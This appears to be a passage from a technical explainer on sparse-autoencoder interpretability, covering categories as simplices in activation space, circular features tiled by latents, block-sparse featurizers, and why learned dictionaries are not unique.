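A category can also be a region of the activation space. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) summarises work by Park and colleagues, who describe categories as polytopes (shapes with flat sides) and find that hierarchies correspond to perpendicular directions. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) adds that the polytope is typically a simplex, which has one corner for each member of the category, so three members form a triangle and four form a tetrahedron.

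The three punctuation marks in the toy example have this form. Their vectors, $p + c_1$, $p + c_2$ and $p + c_3$, are the corners of a triangle whose sides, such as $c_1 - c_2$, are perpendicular to $p$. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) describes the same arrangement for human languages. Three Germanic languages form a triangle and four form a tetrahedron, roughly perpendicular to a direction for the Germanic family. The triangle alone is weak evidence, since any three points that don't lie on a line form one. The distances between languages are stronger evidence because they reflected how similar the languages are.

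In these examples, the region comes with a shared direction, so an SAE can still lose the parent. But a region can also exist without a shared direction. If the three marks' vectors were just $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$, an SAE with one latent per mark would lose nothing, and a later layer could still treat the marks alike by adding up the three directions. Xiong also proposes that several attributes could each set one boundary of the region, so that a token belongs to the category only if it meets all the conditions.

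### Telling a lost parent from a tiled curve

The two kinds of fragmentation leave different traces in the dictionary:

| | Three punctuation latents | Eight clock latents |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between decoder directions | 0.5 for every pair | 0.71 for neighbours, falling to −1 for opposite hours |
| Average decoder direction | Close to $p$ (cosine 0.87) | Zero |
| Latents that fire together | None | Neighbours |
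| Dimensions needed as latents are added | One more for each mark | Always two |
| Missing from the dictionary | A latent for $p$ | The plane and the order around it |

With a real category, an SAE can both lose the parent direction and tile the circle. In the SAE reconstructions that Engels and colleagues examined, the circles also had an "intensity" dimension, which made the shape more like a cone. If every hour in the clock example also contained a shared direction of strength 1, even opposite hours would have a cosine of 0 instead of −1, and the shared direction would be a parent direction that an SAE could lose.

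Subtracting the average decoder direction before comparing the latents separates the two problems. Every pair of seven unordered members then has a cosine of −0.17. If the seven are instead evenly spaced around a circle, the cosine is 0.62 for neighbours, −0.22 for members two steps apart and −0.90 for members three steps apart. Three members are too few for this check, because both arrangements then form the same equilateral triangle.

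Bhalla and colleagues took three latents each for colours, days and temperature and tried five ways of sorting them back into their groups. Sorting by the similarity of decoder directions failed, although Engels and colleagues had found their circles that way. The best methods relied on data about which latents fire together. One of them, an Ising model, estimates how strongly each pair of latents tends to fire together or separately, after controlling for the other latents.

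A meaningful order among latents, in which neighbours overlap and distant ones don't, is a better sign of a curve than exclusion alone. When a curve is split across several latents, those for separate stretches exclude each other, but so do comma and period latents.

A researcher can test whether the model uses the values between two latents by looking for inputs that fall between them and checking whether moving an activation from one to the other changes the output gradually. The result can depend on the layer. Gupta and colleagues got smooth changes when they steered the days near the model's output, but step-like changes at an early layer. A smooth response at a late layer is therefore poor evidence that the model represents intermediate values.

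By these criteria, punctuation looks more like a category with a possible parent than like a curve, because no obvious value lies halfway between a comma and a question mark. But a model could also order some marks by how strong a break they make, from comma to semicolon to period, so it would make sense to look for both a shared direction and an order.

### Blocks of directions

If the missing object is a plane, a dictionary could use planes as its units. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, do this with block-sparse featurizers, which replace each latent with a block of $b$ directions:

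$$\hat{x} = \sum_{g \in S} z_g D_g$$

Here $D_g$ holds the directions of block $g$, and $z_g$ is a list of $b$ coordinates, which can be negative. In two of the three versions they propose, $S$ contains the $k$ blocks whose coordinates have the greatest length $\lVert z_g \rVert$. The third penalizes those lengths instead. Sparsity limits the number of active blocks, but the coordinates within an active block can vary freely. The length shows how strongly a concept is present, and the position within the block shows which value it has.

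One block with two directions covers the whole clock. Its length is 1 at every hour, and its angle gives the hour.

Fel and colleagues first tested the design on artificial sums of lines, circles, spheres and other shapes. They matched each shape to one block and measured how much of the shape's variance that block recovered. The design's three versions scored between 0.93 and 0.97, while single latents in a Top-K SAE scored about 0.53. On DINOv3, an image model, blocks of two to four directions gave the most compact description of the activations. Blocks that could use 16 dimensions used only about three on average.

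They also returned to InceptionV1, an older image classifier in which Cammarata and colleagues had found neurons that each detect curved lines in a narrow range of orientations. Latents in a later SAE filled most of the gaps between these ranges. A single block covered every orientation. The neurons and latents, which had looked like separate detectors, can also be read as parts of one circular variable.

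Blocks could also help with lost parents. A block with three directions can rebuild the comma, period and question mark vectors exactly, and its length is the same for all three, so it would work as a general punctuation unit. It would respond to a new mark, $p + c_4$, with a length of 0.87. But thirty marks would need thirty directions, so small blocks would still split a large category. Fel and colleagues tested image models, so it isn't clear how often blocks would recover broad categories in language.

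Blocks can also split a concept. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, used artificial data with 128 features, half of them curved. Blocks recovered the features with an average score of 0.77, against 0.36 for single SAE latents. Some features were still split between two blocks, even with exactly 128 blocks and the correct number active. Every feature had a single block in at least one of ten training runs, so none was impossible to recover.

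They reduced the problem by allowing only the stronger of two overlapping blocks to be active on an input. A block that is often the stronger can take over the feature permanently. This raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 77 to 90 percent. The opposite error also occurred, with up to three unrelated straight features sharing a block. In real image models, Jerpelea and Ananthram found that most of the features they tested were spread over several blocks. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) uses object labels during training so that blocks keep a recognisable meaning across images, but someone must choose the categories in advance.

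### More than one correct list

If part of a model's activity lies on a continuous circle, there may be no unique list of directions for it. Suppose we rotate all eight clock latents by 10 degrees, so that each one points 40 minutes later. If all times of day are equally common, the new latents have exactly the same average error and penalty as the old ones. Similarly, Fel and colleagues point out that rotating the directions inside a block changes neither the reconstruction nor the block's length. The original and rotated directions span the same plane, and the activations provide no basis for choosing between them.

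Peng and colleagues' uniqueness theorem doesn't apply to the eight clock latents. When two latents can be active at once, the theorem requires any four directions in the dictionary to be linearly independent. The clock latents' directions all lie in one plane, where at most two directions can be linearly independent.

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this freedom helps explain why SAEs trained on the same data disagree. Across different SAEs for Llama, individual decoder directions matched poorly, but the latents' responses along one particular curve agreed closely.

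A simple circle can't explain all of the disagreement, though. No matter how we rotate the eight clock latents, each new one has a cosine of at least 0.92 with an old one, well above the 0.7 threshold Paulo and Belrose used to count latents as shared. Shapes that occupy more dimensions leave more room for dictionaries to differ, but some unmatched latents probably come from imperfect training.

A curve doesn't always make the choice of directions arbitrary. The latents for character count were similar in dictionaries of different sizes, and Gurnee and colleagues describe the way these latents divide the curve as canonical. The days of the week may allow even less freedom. If the activations cluster at seven evenly spaced points on a circle, seven latents pointing at those clusters can reconstruct them perfectly with one latent active at a time. Latents pointing halfway between the days would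 lose 19 percent of the activations' squared length. A circle of separate states can therefore have a unique list of directions, but a circle that the activations fill evenly can't.
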